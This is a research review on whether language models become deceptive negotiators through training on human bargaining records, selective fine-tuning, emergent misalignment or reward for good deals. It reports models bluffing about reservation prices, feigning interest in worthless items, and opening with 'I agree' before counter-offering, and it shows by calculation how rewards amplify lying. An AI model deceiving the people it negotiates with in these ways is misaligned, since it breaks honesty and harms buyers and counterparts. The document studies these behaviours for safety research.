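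Research on dishonesty has also had problems with fabricated data. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a well-known paper on signing honesty pledges, after Data Colada published evidence that data in one of its experiments had been fabricated. Its authors included Mazar and Ariely, whose Ten Commandments experiment failed to replicate, and Shu, Gino and Bazerman, who wrote the 2011 paper on disengagement after cheating. *Psychological Science* retracted two more papers in 2023. The main estimates of how well traits predict lying do not depend on this work, since none of the 16 studies came from those five researchers. Heck and colleagues and Rassin and colleagues have also made their data public for anyone to check.

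## What recorded human negotiations contain and how selection changes it

Anyone who trains a language model on records of human bargaining trains it partly on the words of liars. The model might therefore come to bargain like the most deceptive people in the records. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The records contain deceptive negotiators.
2. Deceptive negotiators are over-represented in the records, or influence the model more than honest ones do.
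3. A model trained on the records acquires their tendency to deceive, and not just their phrases.
4. Later training does not remove that tendency.

If deceptive negotiators were present in the records but not over-represented, a model that copied the records perfectly would lie about as often as the average person in them. That may be too often for a sales agent, but it is less often than the most deceptive bargainers lie. Researchers can check who wrote the records, and in what proportions, without studying any model.

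### The main collections

Most public records of bargaining come from researchers who build dialogue systems. They needed many conversations in a standard form, so they paid people online to play roles. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) created the CraigslistBargain collection, described in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, by hiring Mechanical Turk workers to play buyers and sellers of goods advertised on Craigslist. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, had workers play neighbours at a campsite dividing extra food, water and firewood. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, recruited people from more than 75 countries to argue over a basketball jersey that a customer had bought for a sick nephew.

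*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recorded business-school students at the end of a negotiation course, some bargaining with each other and most with an AI model. *FishBargain* (Kong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations between real buyers and sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. In the board game Diplomacy, players often break alliances they have made in private messages. Peskov and colleagues (2020) published messages from twelve games, with labels from the players showing which of their own messages contained a lie.

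| Collection | Size | What participants stood to gain | Did the researchers measure lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CraigslistBargain (He and colleagues) | 6,682 conversations | Pay for acting out a sale | No |
| CaSiNo (Chawla and colleagues) | 1,030 conversations | $2, plus up to $3 | No |
| Diplomacy messages (Peskov and colleagues) | 12 games | Winning the game | Yes, by asking the senders |
| KODIS (Hale and colleagues) | 4,061 participants | $3.50, plus up to $3 | No |
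| Xianyu conversations (Kong and colleagues) | 11,130 conversations | A real sale | No |
| PieArena (Zhu and colleagues) | 167 sessions with people | Course credit and a $200 lottery | In AI models' messages |

Developers train models on such records. *AgreeMate* (2024) describes language models fine-tuned on Deal or No Deal, a collection of negotiations in which two people split up books, hats and balls. The models were then tested on CraigslistBargain. But some records have restrictions on their use. Zhu and colleagues told their students that nobody would use the transcripts to train AI, and Hale and colleagues allow only non-commercial use of theirs.

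Some newer collections contain little human bargaining, or none. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agent* (2025) starts from 10,000 real marketplace conversations but uses a model to reduce them to a list of what buyers try to do. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) has two AI agents bargain in scenarios, most of which allow them to misrepresent the product or their own position. The designer's rules therefore determine how much deception the data contain, rather than anyone's character. The paper warns that tuning negotiators under such rules could teach them to lie. Even KODIS is partly artificial, because in about 750 of its disputes a participant who had waited too long for a partner argued with the language model GPT-4 instead.

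### What participants could lie about

In CraigslistBargain, only the buyer has a secret, a target price of 50%, 70% or 90% of the asking price. The seller is given just the advertisement. He et al. encouraged the workers to embellish, and they did. One seller said that a ten-year-old television "works like a champ" and had no scratches, though the worker had never owned it. A buyer asked for a lower price, saying that her mother was very sick.

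These claims are hard to classify. Both workers knew that no television would actually be sold, so an invented illness was arguably part of the role. But the text a model trains on is the same whether the mother's illness was real, part of the role or a lie.

In CaSiNo, the researchers assigned each player's priorities at random and then asked for reasons from the player's own camping experience. One player said they needed firewood because of arthritis. Some of these reasons were presumably true and others made up to fit the assigned priorities.

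An example conversation in Chawla and colleagues' paper shows how easily deception escapes notice. Water was the second player's lowest priority, and that player had written beforehand, "We don't drink water that often." When the first player asked for extra water, the second replied that water was "a little important to us too" and suggested getting more food, the second player's top priority, in exchange. The second player ended up with 22 points and the first with 19.

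The reply was not strictly false, because each package of water was worth three points. It looks more like paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, or like pretending to want something in order to "concede" it. The annotators labelled it "coordination", one of their nine persuasion strategies, none of which concerned honesty.

KODIS has the opposite problem, because it contains accusations of lying where there may have been no lie. Hale and colleagues gave the two sides conflicting versions of events so that they would argue about the facts. In one conversation, the buyer insists that the website advertised a Kobe jersey, while the seller insists that it named no player and finally calls the buyer a liar and a thief. Both may have been repeating what the researchers had told them.

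The Xianyu traders had real money at stake and defects to hide, but nobody inspected the goods or knew the traders' reservation prices, so there is no way to tell which of their claims were false.

### Who the liars are

The first premise is about deceptive people, so a few deceptive messages are not enough to support it. CaSiNo comes closest to describing its writers' dispositions, because Chawla and colleagues measured each participant's social value orientation and five broad personality traits. They classified 463 people as prosocial (cooperative) and 364 as proself, and could not classify another 19. In the experiments on social value orientation, proselfs generally deceived more than prosocials, so this collection probably contains many people inclined to deceive.

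A researcher could also compare what each CaSiNo player claimed to want with the priorities that player had been assigned, then count the lies about priorities separately for proself and prosocial players. This would take little work because the conversations are public.

Jahan and Mell (2024), in *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, recorded both personality and lies, but their 258 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, bargained with a computer program. The software logged whether each person lied about their preferences or about having another deal available, but a technical fault left these logs for only 64 people. Those who had lied rated themselves as less truthful afterwards, which suggests that anonymous bargainers will admit to lying.

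Jahan and Mell compared personality only with people's self-reports, not with the logged lies. Oddly, people who scored high on openness and conscientiousness agreed more strongly both that they had been truthful and that success had required deception. They may have been readier to agree with any statement.

None of this contradicts the first premise. Given how many people lie in staged negotiations, thousands of conversations very likely include some habitual liars. But most of the lies probably come from people with unremarkable personalities. In the earlier calculation from Jones and Paulhus's coin-flip study, the most Machiavellian tenth of people did only about a fifth of the cheating.

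### Labelled lies in Diplomacy

The Diplomacy messages are the only human conversations in the table with lies marked individually. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a test sample of 1,000 of these messages, of which 80 were lies. Its main subject is lies termed "deceptive moves", which make up less than 1.7% of all the messages.

The 8% rate is a share of messages, so it can't be compared directly with the 22% of managers who lied in Aquino and colleagues' hiring negotiations. If every message had an independent 8% chance of being a lie, someone who sent 30 messages would have a 92% chance of lying at least once. Lies probably cluster in certain players and moments, so the true chance would be lower.

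The labels also miss deception that involves no false statement. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), some top Diplomacy players deceive others without saying anything untrue. A model trained to avoid only the messages labelled as lies could still learn from these players how to mislead.

Diplomacy is also a poor guide to ordinary commerce, because betrayal is an accepted part of the game and a player who never lies may be playing badly.

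### How selection changes the mix

Developers seldom train on everything they have. A company that wants a good sales agent might keep only the conversations in which the seller got a good price. If liars get better prices, they will make up a larger share of the data that remains.

Suppose 22% of negotiators lie, as in the hiring negotiations, and suppose liars reach the top quarter of outcomes twice as often as honest negotiators. The 22% comes from an experiment, but the doubling is an assumption made for the example. Let q be an honest negotiator's chance of reaching the top quarter. Then

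.22 × 2q + .78 × q = .25

which gives a q of about .205. About 41% of liars and 20% of honest negotiators reach the top quarter. The liars' share of that quarter is

(.22 × 2) ÷ (.22 × 2 + .78) = .36

so keeping only the best deals raises the share of liars from 22% to about 36%. The table shows how much this depends on the assumed advantage.

| Liars' chance of reaching the top quarter, compared with honest negotiators' | Share of liars in the selected data |
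|---|---|
| Half as high | 12% |
| The same | 22% |
| One and a half times as high | 30% |
| Twice as high | 36% |
| Three times as high | 46% |

There is some reason to expect liars to do better, since the managers who lied in the hiring negotiations agreed to lower salaries. But doubling is a generous assumption. If outcomes follow a bell curve, doubling requires liars to do about 0.6 standard deviations better than honest negotiators on average, or a correlation of about .24 between lying and the outcome.

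Zhu and colleagues provide a rough comparison from negotiations between AI models. A model that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent got 1.9 percentage points more of the gains from the deal. That is a correlation of at most .14, by a rough conversion from their published estimates. People may profit more or less from lying than these models did. The models that lied more may also have bargained harder in other ways.

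Selection can also remove liars. In the Canadian ticket-haggling study, students with high dark-triad scores did worse than others when they negotiated online. If the people who do worse in text also lie more, keeping the best written deals would lower the share of liars. If liars reached the top quarter half as often as honest negotiators, their share would fall from 22% to 12%.

In CaSiNo, players who appealed to fairness for their own benefit scored slightly fewer points (r = -.08), so selecting the highest scorers would leave slightly fewer such appeals. These appeals are competitive but not necessarily dishonest, so the result provides little evidence about liars.

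The researchers who built these collections do not describe selecting conversations by who got the better deal. Chawla and colleagues removed unfinished conversations, very short messages and swearing. Kong and colleagues kept conversations that involved bargaining and had a model and human annotators clean them. Such filters could remove careless or abusive people but would not remove a polite, fluent liar.

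### Other ways to gain influence

People who write more contribute more to the training data. The researchers who built Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, observed that the top 5% of players on one website sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. If liars made up 22% of players and wrote twice as much as everybody else, they would write 36% of the text. Whether liars do write more is unknown.

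Researchers may also include extra deception because they want to study it. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) published sequences of Diplomacy messages between players who had been helping each other, and half of the sequences end in betrayal. An even split is useful for learning to predict betrayal, but if a developer trained a negotiation model on these sequences, half of the alliances in its training data would end in betrayal, however rare betrayals were in the original games.

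Selecting tactics from recorded negotiations can make one of them more common than it was among human sellers. For their sales agent, Kong and colleagues used language models to summarise common bargaining techniques from real conversations into a list of seven. One is to create urgency by warning that the item may soon sell out or become more expensive. The agent picks a technique at random for each message. If each is equally likely, it will try to create urgency in about one message in seven, regardless of how often human sellers did so or whether anybody else wants the item. The agent could do this without resembling a deceptive seller in any other way.

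Even strong selection for good deals would barely change the personalities of the people in the data. If a trait such as Machiavellianism correlates at .20 with lying, liars would score about half a standard deviation higher on it than honest negotiators. Raising the share of liars from 22% to 36% would then raise the average score by only about 0.07 standard deviations, assuming the selection worked entirely through lying. The training data would contain many more lies, but the negotiators would be hardly more Machiavellian on average. The second premise is therefore more plausible for deceptive acts than for deceptive people.

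### What low-stakes crowdwork leaves out

A CaSiNo player earned 8.33 cents a point, so one more package of the most valuable item was worth about 42 cents. Gerlach and colleagues found that people lie more in two-player games when the stakes are higher, which suggests that these conversations contain less lying than negotiations over a house or a salary. But the players were anonymous and would probably never meet again, and high Machs seem to lie most when it is safe. It is unclear which effect is larger.

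The participants are also unusual. To take part in CaSiNo, workers needed at least 500 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate, so they had a good work record to protect. Before bargaining, they watched a tutorial that advised them to open with a high offer and discuss their preferences. The PieArena students had just finished a negotiation course. These records show how people negotiate after training, and they include few professional negotiators and probably no career fraudsters.

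Crowdwork also leaves out what happens after the deal. A CaSiNo conversation has about a dozen messages and ends when the players agree or walk away. No buyer returns because the car won't start, and no seller loses customers or gets sued. A model trained on such conversations therefore gets data on the price a lie obtained, but none on the later consequences for the liar. Longer relationships also produce other kinds of lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives the example of a Diplomacy player who breaks a promise and then claims to have typed the order wrong.

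### Advice, fiction and forums

A language model has usually learned a good deal about bargaining before a developer trains it on any of these collections, because its initial training includes general web text such as negotiation advice, sales manuals, novels and forum posts about buying cars. CraigslistBargain contains under a million words, while developers train large models on trillions, so the specialised collections matter mainly for fine-tuning.

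General text often identifies lies that a transcript leaves unmarked. If a seller in a transcript says that another buyer is coming at five o'clock, the transcript gives no way to check whether this is true. A novelist can tell the reader that the other buyer does not exist. An advice writer can explain why sellers invent rival buyers, and recommend the trick or warn against it. From such text a model can learn to connect false statements with the motives behind them, which it could hardly do from CraigslistBargain alone.

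Deception is probably more common in this text than in real bargaining, because people have more reason to write about a dealer who cheated them than about an uneventful purchase, and honest haggling makes a dull story. But many of these writers condemn the lie or describe the harm it did, so the text doesn't necessarily over-represent approval of deception.

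## Whether a language model takes on the dispositions of the people it imitates

A model that only imitates recorded conversations should lie about as often as the people in them do on average. But experiments since 2025 have found that fine-tuning on a small amount of bad material can change how a model behaves on subjects the material doesn't cover. The experiments used wrong medical advice, insecure code and answers to personality questionnaires. Apparently nobody has yet tried fine-tuning a model on negotiators' lies.

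### Predicting a mixture of authors

A model can better predict the next line of a conversation about a car sale if it can tell from the earlier lines what kind of seller is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts. It describes the hypothesis that models learn to simulate personas because inferring them makes text easier to predict.

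With only two kinds of seller, the prediction is a weighted average:

chance of a reply = (chance the seller is a liar × chance a liar would write it) + (chance the seller is honest × chance an honest seller would write it)

*R²A* (2026) gives a version that covers every possible persona. The formula describes the model's behavior and does not require the model to have separate parts for choosing a persona and acting it out.

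The weights change as the conversation goes on. Suppose 22% of sellers are liars, and a seller opens with "Cash only, and it has to go today", which a liar is ten times as likely to write as an honest seller. The chance that this seller is a liar is then

(.22 × 10) ÷ (.22 × 10 + .78) = .74

If liars always deny the car's faults and honest sellers never do, the chance that the model writes a denial rises from 22% to 74%. An opening line ten times as likely to come from an honest seller as from a liar would instead lower it to about 3%. Five weaker, independent clues, each twice as likely to come from a liar as from an honest seller, would together raise it from 22% to 90%.

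These shifts cancel out over many conversations. Suppose 10% of liars and 1% of honest sellers open with the cash-only line. About 3% of conversations then start with it, and in the other 97% the chance that the seller is a liar drops slightly, to 20.4%. The average across all conversations is still 22%, so plain imitation reproduces the mix of sellers without giving extra weight to the most deceptive.

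In a single conversation, though, the model may write like a consistent liar. Once it has written one false denial, that denial is a strong clue that the speaker lies, and later replies will tend to be dishonest too.

Developers can also make a model favour more probable words, which exaggerates whatever the context suggests. If the answer were a single yes or no, a "temperature" setting of 0.5 would square both probabilities and rescale them to add up to one. A 22% chance of lying would fall to 7%, and a 74% chance would rise to 89%.

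### Wrong answers that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

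The mixture of authors may explain this. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and would give bad answers on other subjects too. Fine-tuning on many such examples could change how much weight the model gives each author in every conversation, not just in one, as an opening line does.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether the effect extends to dishonesty. They compared a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure, such as when it had to reassure customers about a product under investigation for harmful substances. They counted a model as dishonest if it contradicted its own neutral answer, which separates lying from ignorance.

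Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on either correct or incorrect material. On one part of the test, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. But training on incorrect mathematics did not lower honesty on a part of the test about disinformation.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found uneven effects. From a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, they could partly predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out tendencies a model already has.

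### How much bad material it takes

Records of real bargaining mix honest and dishonest conversations, so experiments that mix good and bad examples are more relevant. Hu and colleagues added wrong medical answers to ordinary training data in various proportions. The table shows how often the resulting models behaved deceptively on a second test, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer.

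| Wrong answers, relative to the ordinary data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | – | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | – |
| 50% | 26.7% | – |

Qwen's rate rose steadily, while Llama's went up and down with no clear pattern. The percentages imply that the test had about 180 scenarios, so Qwen's increase at 2% is seven more deceptive answers, which could easily be chance.

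When wrong answers made up 1% of the data, Qwen's score for honesty under pressure was 25% below the original model's, and Llama's was 8% below. If the models had only copied the new mix of authors, a 1% change in the data should have made very little difference.

But harmless training also changed these scores a lot. When wrong answers made up 2% of the training data, Llama's honesty score was about 10% lower than the original model's and about 40% lower than that of a copy trained only on ordinary data. So the ordinary data alone must have raised the score by about half. Because the scores are this sensitive to harmless data, a single result at 1% or 2% needs to be repeated before anyone treats it as a threshold.

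Hu and colleagues also tested a form of selection. They had simulated users, some with harmful wishes, chat with a model acting as a therapist and rate its replies, then fine-tuned the model on the highest-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% when none of the users had harmful wishes, 30.5% when a tenth did and 36.5% when all did. This resembles training a sales agent on the conversations that ended in the best deals, except that the researchers selected conversations by user ratings.

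### Training on the Mach IV

Training a model on personality questionnaires is the closest anyone has come to giving it a negotiator's personality. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to give the most Machiavellian answer to each of 36 statements, 20 from the Mach IV and 16 from the newer scale by Dahling et al. They built other training sets from questionnaires on narcissism and psychopathy.

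The models then answered a dark triad questionnaire that shares no statements with the training sets. Those trained to be Machiavellian averaged 4.22 out of 5 for Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 for the original models. The models also played a game in which a player can gain by sending another player a false message. Out of three chances, the Machiavellian models lied 1.43 times on average, compared with 1.03 for the original models.

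Random answering explains at most part of the extra lying. Training on such short answers damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, and a model that answered at random would also lie about 1.5 times out of three. But random answers would have lowered honesty just as much in three other trials, where telling the truth helped the other player, and there the average fell only from 2.41 honest answers to 2.23.

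The narcissism questionnaire had a bigger effect on lying than the Machiavellian ones, with 1.62 lies. Lulla and colleagues also tested people. Among the 277 with complete data, lying in the same game helped predict narcissism but not Machiavellianism. The training seems to have produced a generally unpleasant character more than a specifically Machiavellian one, since every dark version of the models scored high on all three traits.

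Models trained on the opposite answers had lower dark triad scores than the original models. A few dozen examples can therefore raise or lower a model's scores. But these examples were deliberately extreme and all fit one personality, whereas a collection of negotiations contains mostly ordinary remarks from people with hundreds of different personalities.

### Traits as directions inside a model

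As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent a character trait as a direction in these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers need only a description of the trait to find its vector. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

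persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of the vector while the model is writing strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor whether the trait is growing stronger, for instance during fine-tuning.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse emergent misalignment with this kind of method. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then steered it in two ways with an honesty vector taken from the model before fine-tuning.

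| Model | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the risky advice | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| After the risky advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| After, with steering towards honesty | 74.6% and 79.4% | 20.8% and 24.2% |

The old honesty vector still worked, so the bad training had apparently not destroyed the model's internal representation of honesty. The steered model scored higher for honesty than the original, but it still gave a misaligned answer more than a fifth of the time. Dishonesty and other bad behaviour therefore do not seem to be a single trait that one correction can remove. Steering also does not change the model's weights, so it helps only while it is switched on.

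### Asking a model about its personality

An easier way to look for Machiavellianism in a model would be to give it the questionnaire. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports that early models mostly scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism than on psychopathy, but that most models' scores varied much more than people's do.

The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, told seven models that they were applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre or undergoing an evaluation for a court. Most models gave less Machiavellian answers when looking good would help them and more Machiavellian answers when looking bad would. Human applicants do this too, but researchers assume that a person has a real level of the trait behind the faked score, and it is less clear that a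 model does.

The more important test is whether the answers predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour on four tasks. Broad personality scores predicted almost nothing. Answers about what the model intended to do in the particular task predicted behaviour much better, with an average correlation of .40 on three of the tasks. Specific intentions also predict people's behaviour better than broad traits do.

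However, the .40 comes from models that could still see their answers to the questions when they did the task. When the researchers put the two in separate conversations, the link remained for some behaviours but disappeared for others, such as giving in to other people's opinions. Their honesty task was about how confident a model was in its answers, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would lie to a buyer.

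*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire based on how models vary, rather than one designed for people, which may suit models badly. It still found that models' self-descriptions matched their behaviour only for wordiness. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found a poor match in 25 models, even when the situations used to test behaviour closely followed the questionnaire's statements.

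A model may also be able to reproduce Machiavellians' answers to a questionnaire without behaving like them. The Mach IV answers of 73,489 volunteers are public, and *SimBench* (2025) uses them to test how well models simulate people's responses. The lies that Lulla and colleagues counted are therefore better evidence of a disposition than the Machiavellianism scores.

### Giving a model a personality

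Developers can also assign a model a personality in its instructions. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave three models personalities described with phrases such as "very kind" or "a bit kind". They had the models argue the KODIS collection's dispute over a basketball jersey and compared the results with 248 disputes between people.

In all three models, more agreeable personalities got worse results for themselves. Among the people, none of the five broad traits significantly predicted how well they did. The models seem to have expressed their personalities more strongly than people do. Part of the difference may come from the design, because the researchers also made agreeable models put more weight on getting or giving an apology, which affected how they scored the deals. The researchers did not measure deception.

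Instructions about manner can also affect results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that, in a competition between AI negotiators, agents whose instructions stressed dominance claimed more of the value in the deals they reached, while warmth was important to success overall. Lulla and colleagues cite evidence that prompting a model to be Machiavellian makes it deceive.

These results show that a model can play a ruthless negotiator when asked to, which is different from becoming one through training. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose using assigned personalities to test theories of negotiation. But they warn that an agent can seem warm or dominant without having the stable disposition a person would have. They also leave open whether Machiavellianism is more than high dominance and low warmth.

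### Many authors or one character

The evidence supports two views of what a model is. The first is that it is a simulator that can write like any of the people whose text it learned from and has no settled disposition of its own. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), models wrote posts and comments under assigned personas. A classifier picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of attempts, compared with 2.3% by chance. The shifting questionnaire scores also fit this view. If this view is right, a model trained on the writing of many liars could still bargain honestly when its instructions and the conversation suggest an honest speaker.

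On the other view, training after the first stage gives the model one default character, usually a helpful assistant, and further data can reshape that character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports an attempt to locate this default by computing a vector for each of many characters. In several models, the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. The strongest argument for this view is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give bad medical advice also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. A model that only matched its context should give the bad advice only in medical conversations.

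The two views are compatible. In 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed the persona selection model, in which early training teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and later training and context determine which one appears. Neither view gives a reason to expect a language model to imitate the most deceptive bargainers by default. It would do so only if the context brought out such a persona, or if enough consistent examples changed its default character.

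Negotiation records may be a poor source of such examples because they seldom show which statements are lies. A model that has learned some medicine can recognise bad medical advice and so connect it with a bad adviser. But a model trained on transcripts of car sales may learn only that sellers praise their cars, and then praise any car it has to sell. That would mislead buyers, but it is closer to carelessness about the truth than to a liar's disposition. The model is more likely to learn to lie if the training data also include the seller's private information, because the data then show when the seller's statements contradict what the seller knows.

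### An experiment with the campsite negotiations

No published experiment appears to have trained separate models on negotiators with different traits. Chawla and colleagues warn that deception could carry over into systems trained on human negotiations. Their CaSiNo dataset would allow a direct test because it records each player's social value orientation and private priorities.

Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on the messages of the proself players, a second on those of the prosocial players and a third on the natural mix. If all players wrote about equally often, the proself players wrote roughly 5,000 messages and the prosocial players 6,500, so the researchers would have to cut the sets to the same size. Each training example should include the player's private priorities, so that false claims can be identified. The three copies would then bargain with the same scripted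 opponents, and the researchers would count each copy's false claims about its priorities.

Suppose the proself copy lied in 40% of negotiations and the prosocial copy in 20%. The proself players are about 44% of those the collection classifies, so plain imitation predicts that the third copy would lie in

.44 × .40 + .56 × .20 = .29

or 29% of negotiations. A rate close to 40% would suggest that the model had taken on the disposition of the more deceptive group. To check that it had learned more than phrases about firewood, the researchers could also have each copy sell a car with a known fault. They would need several training runs of each kind, and a comparison in which they sorted the players at random.

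They should first check that the proself players in CaSiNo lied more than the prosocial ones. Otherwise the experiment could not test whether a tendency to deceive carries over to the model.

### Whether later training removes the tendency

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, partly by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kinds those people prefer. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in simulated conversations, such as a seller describing a house to a possible buyer. They used another model to estimate what the listener ended up believing, then measured how far those beliefs were from the truth. This measure captures omissions and misleading true statements as well as lies, but it can also count honest mistakes as deception.

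With ordinary instructions, the models deceived the listener in about 26% of their turns. Models given the usual training on human ratings still deceived at an average rate of 43%. Training a model specifically to avoid misleading the listener reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions. Standard training therefore does not reliably remove deception, but training against deception can remove much of it. Because the source of the deception is unknown, we cannot conclude from these figures that a tendency learned from human liars survived training.

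*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a persona may be weak under a model's default instructions but strong when a prompt asks for it. The paper tries to make unwanted personas hard to bring out even with such a prompt. A developer who tests a sales agent only with its normal instructions could miss a deceptive persona that a different prompt would reveal.

Later training can add deception that a model did not learn by imitating people. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), rewarding models for better bargaining results produced deceptive strategies.

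## Deception that models learn from rewards for good deals

A model could also learn to deceive because deception earns a higher score in training. If developers reward a sales model only for its results, and false claims improve those results, training will make false claims more common. This can happen even if the data contains no transcripts from liars and nobody tells the model to lie.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model selling cars hides a fault in 5% of its attempts. As in Rogers and colleagues' imagined car sale, a lie sells the car 80% of the time and the truth 30%, and the model gets one point per sale. In one simple kind of reward training, each round changes the odds of lying as follows:

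new odds = old odds × e^(step size × difference in average reward)

The difference in reward is .8 − .3 = .5. With a step size of 1, the odds of lying grow by about 65% a round, and after six rounds the model lies more often than not. It would take three rounds if the model started at 22%, the share of managers who lied in the hiring negotiations, and ten if it started at 1%. The amount of lying in the original data therefore affects how fast the model comes to lie mostly, more than whether it does. But if the model never lies at the start, it won't learn to from the reward, because odds of zero stay at zero.

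Real models sometimes lie without such training. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, had four models sell cars with known defects, negotiate job offers and do three other tasks, without ever telling them to deceive. A model would sometimes answer honestly and sometimes deceptively from the same starting point. The researchers kept only starting points that produced both, so their data don't show how common deception was. They identified deception by comparing each reply with hidden facts, such as the list of defects, rather than relying on anyone's opinion.

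### Feigned interest in worthless items

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to report deception in models trained to get good deals. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each valued differently. A small model trained to imitate these conversations gave in too easily, so the researchers tried two ways of making it pursue points.

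One was reward training, in which the model practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The other was planning, in which the model drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each candidate, and sent the one with the best expected score. The table shows how each version scored against people, counting a failed negotiation as zero out of ten.

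| Version | Model's average score | Person's average score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The reward-trained model scored 7.1 points to the imitation model's 4.2, but people were less willing to put up with its demands and walked away more often.

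Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which their models showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a concession. They don't say how many. Their printed example comes from the version that combined reward training with planning. In it, two hats were worth five points each to the model, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The model first offered the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, gave up the books and got all ten points.

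The example may not show deception. Asking for worthless books carries no penalty and is not a false statement, so the request could just be a greedy opening. Still, a person who did this on purpose would be using the tactic that O'Connor and Carnevale found in 28% of human negotiations.

Lewis and colleagues say that the models learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. They reason that people in the data were generally honest, so a model that only imitates them would rarely produce a deceptive message, while a model that pursues points might choose one to score more. They don't report measuring how honest those people were. The planning version also used the reward to choose among messages drafted by a model that had learned from people, so it was limited to what that model could already write.

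The combined version also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. This annoyed people, and it could mislead them even if nobody in the data had lied. Lewis and colleagues suggest that messages beginning this way usually came near the end of the human conversations, when the other side had stopped arguing. The model apparently learned that this opening made its offer more likely to succeed.

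### Bluffing over rice and soap

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen tested newer models before and after reward training. The models bargained over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and canned tuna. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

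The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. There were four conditions: both sides knew both reservation prices, only the buyer knew both, only the seller knew both, or each side knew only its own. Each model completed eight trials for each of the ten goods in each condition, or 320 in total.

Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the messages' honesty from 0 to 4. A 0 meant an outright lie about one's own limit, and a 1 meant misleading the other side without technically lying. A 2, the neutral score, meant withholding damaging information without misleading anyone, and higher scores meant more openness. Five models available in spring 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when only they knew both limits. The researchers had not yet trained any of them to bargain.

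In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling bread and would have accepted $1.32, but it wrote that it could not go below $2.30. Many human negotiators consider such a bluff normal. The goods in the game had no hidden defects, so low honesty scores are not evidence that a model would lie about whether a car starts.

Despite their dishonesty, the models did not get good deals. The side that knew both limits got only 28% to 42% of the money available between them, although economic theory predicts it should get most of it. It usually made concessions towards the other side's ambitious opening price. The bluffs may still have helped, because an honest player in the same position might have done even worse.

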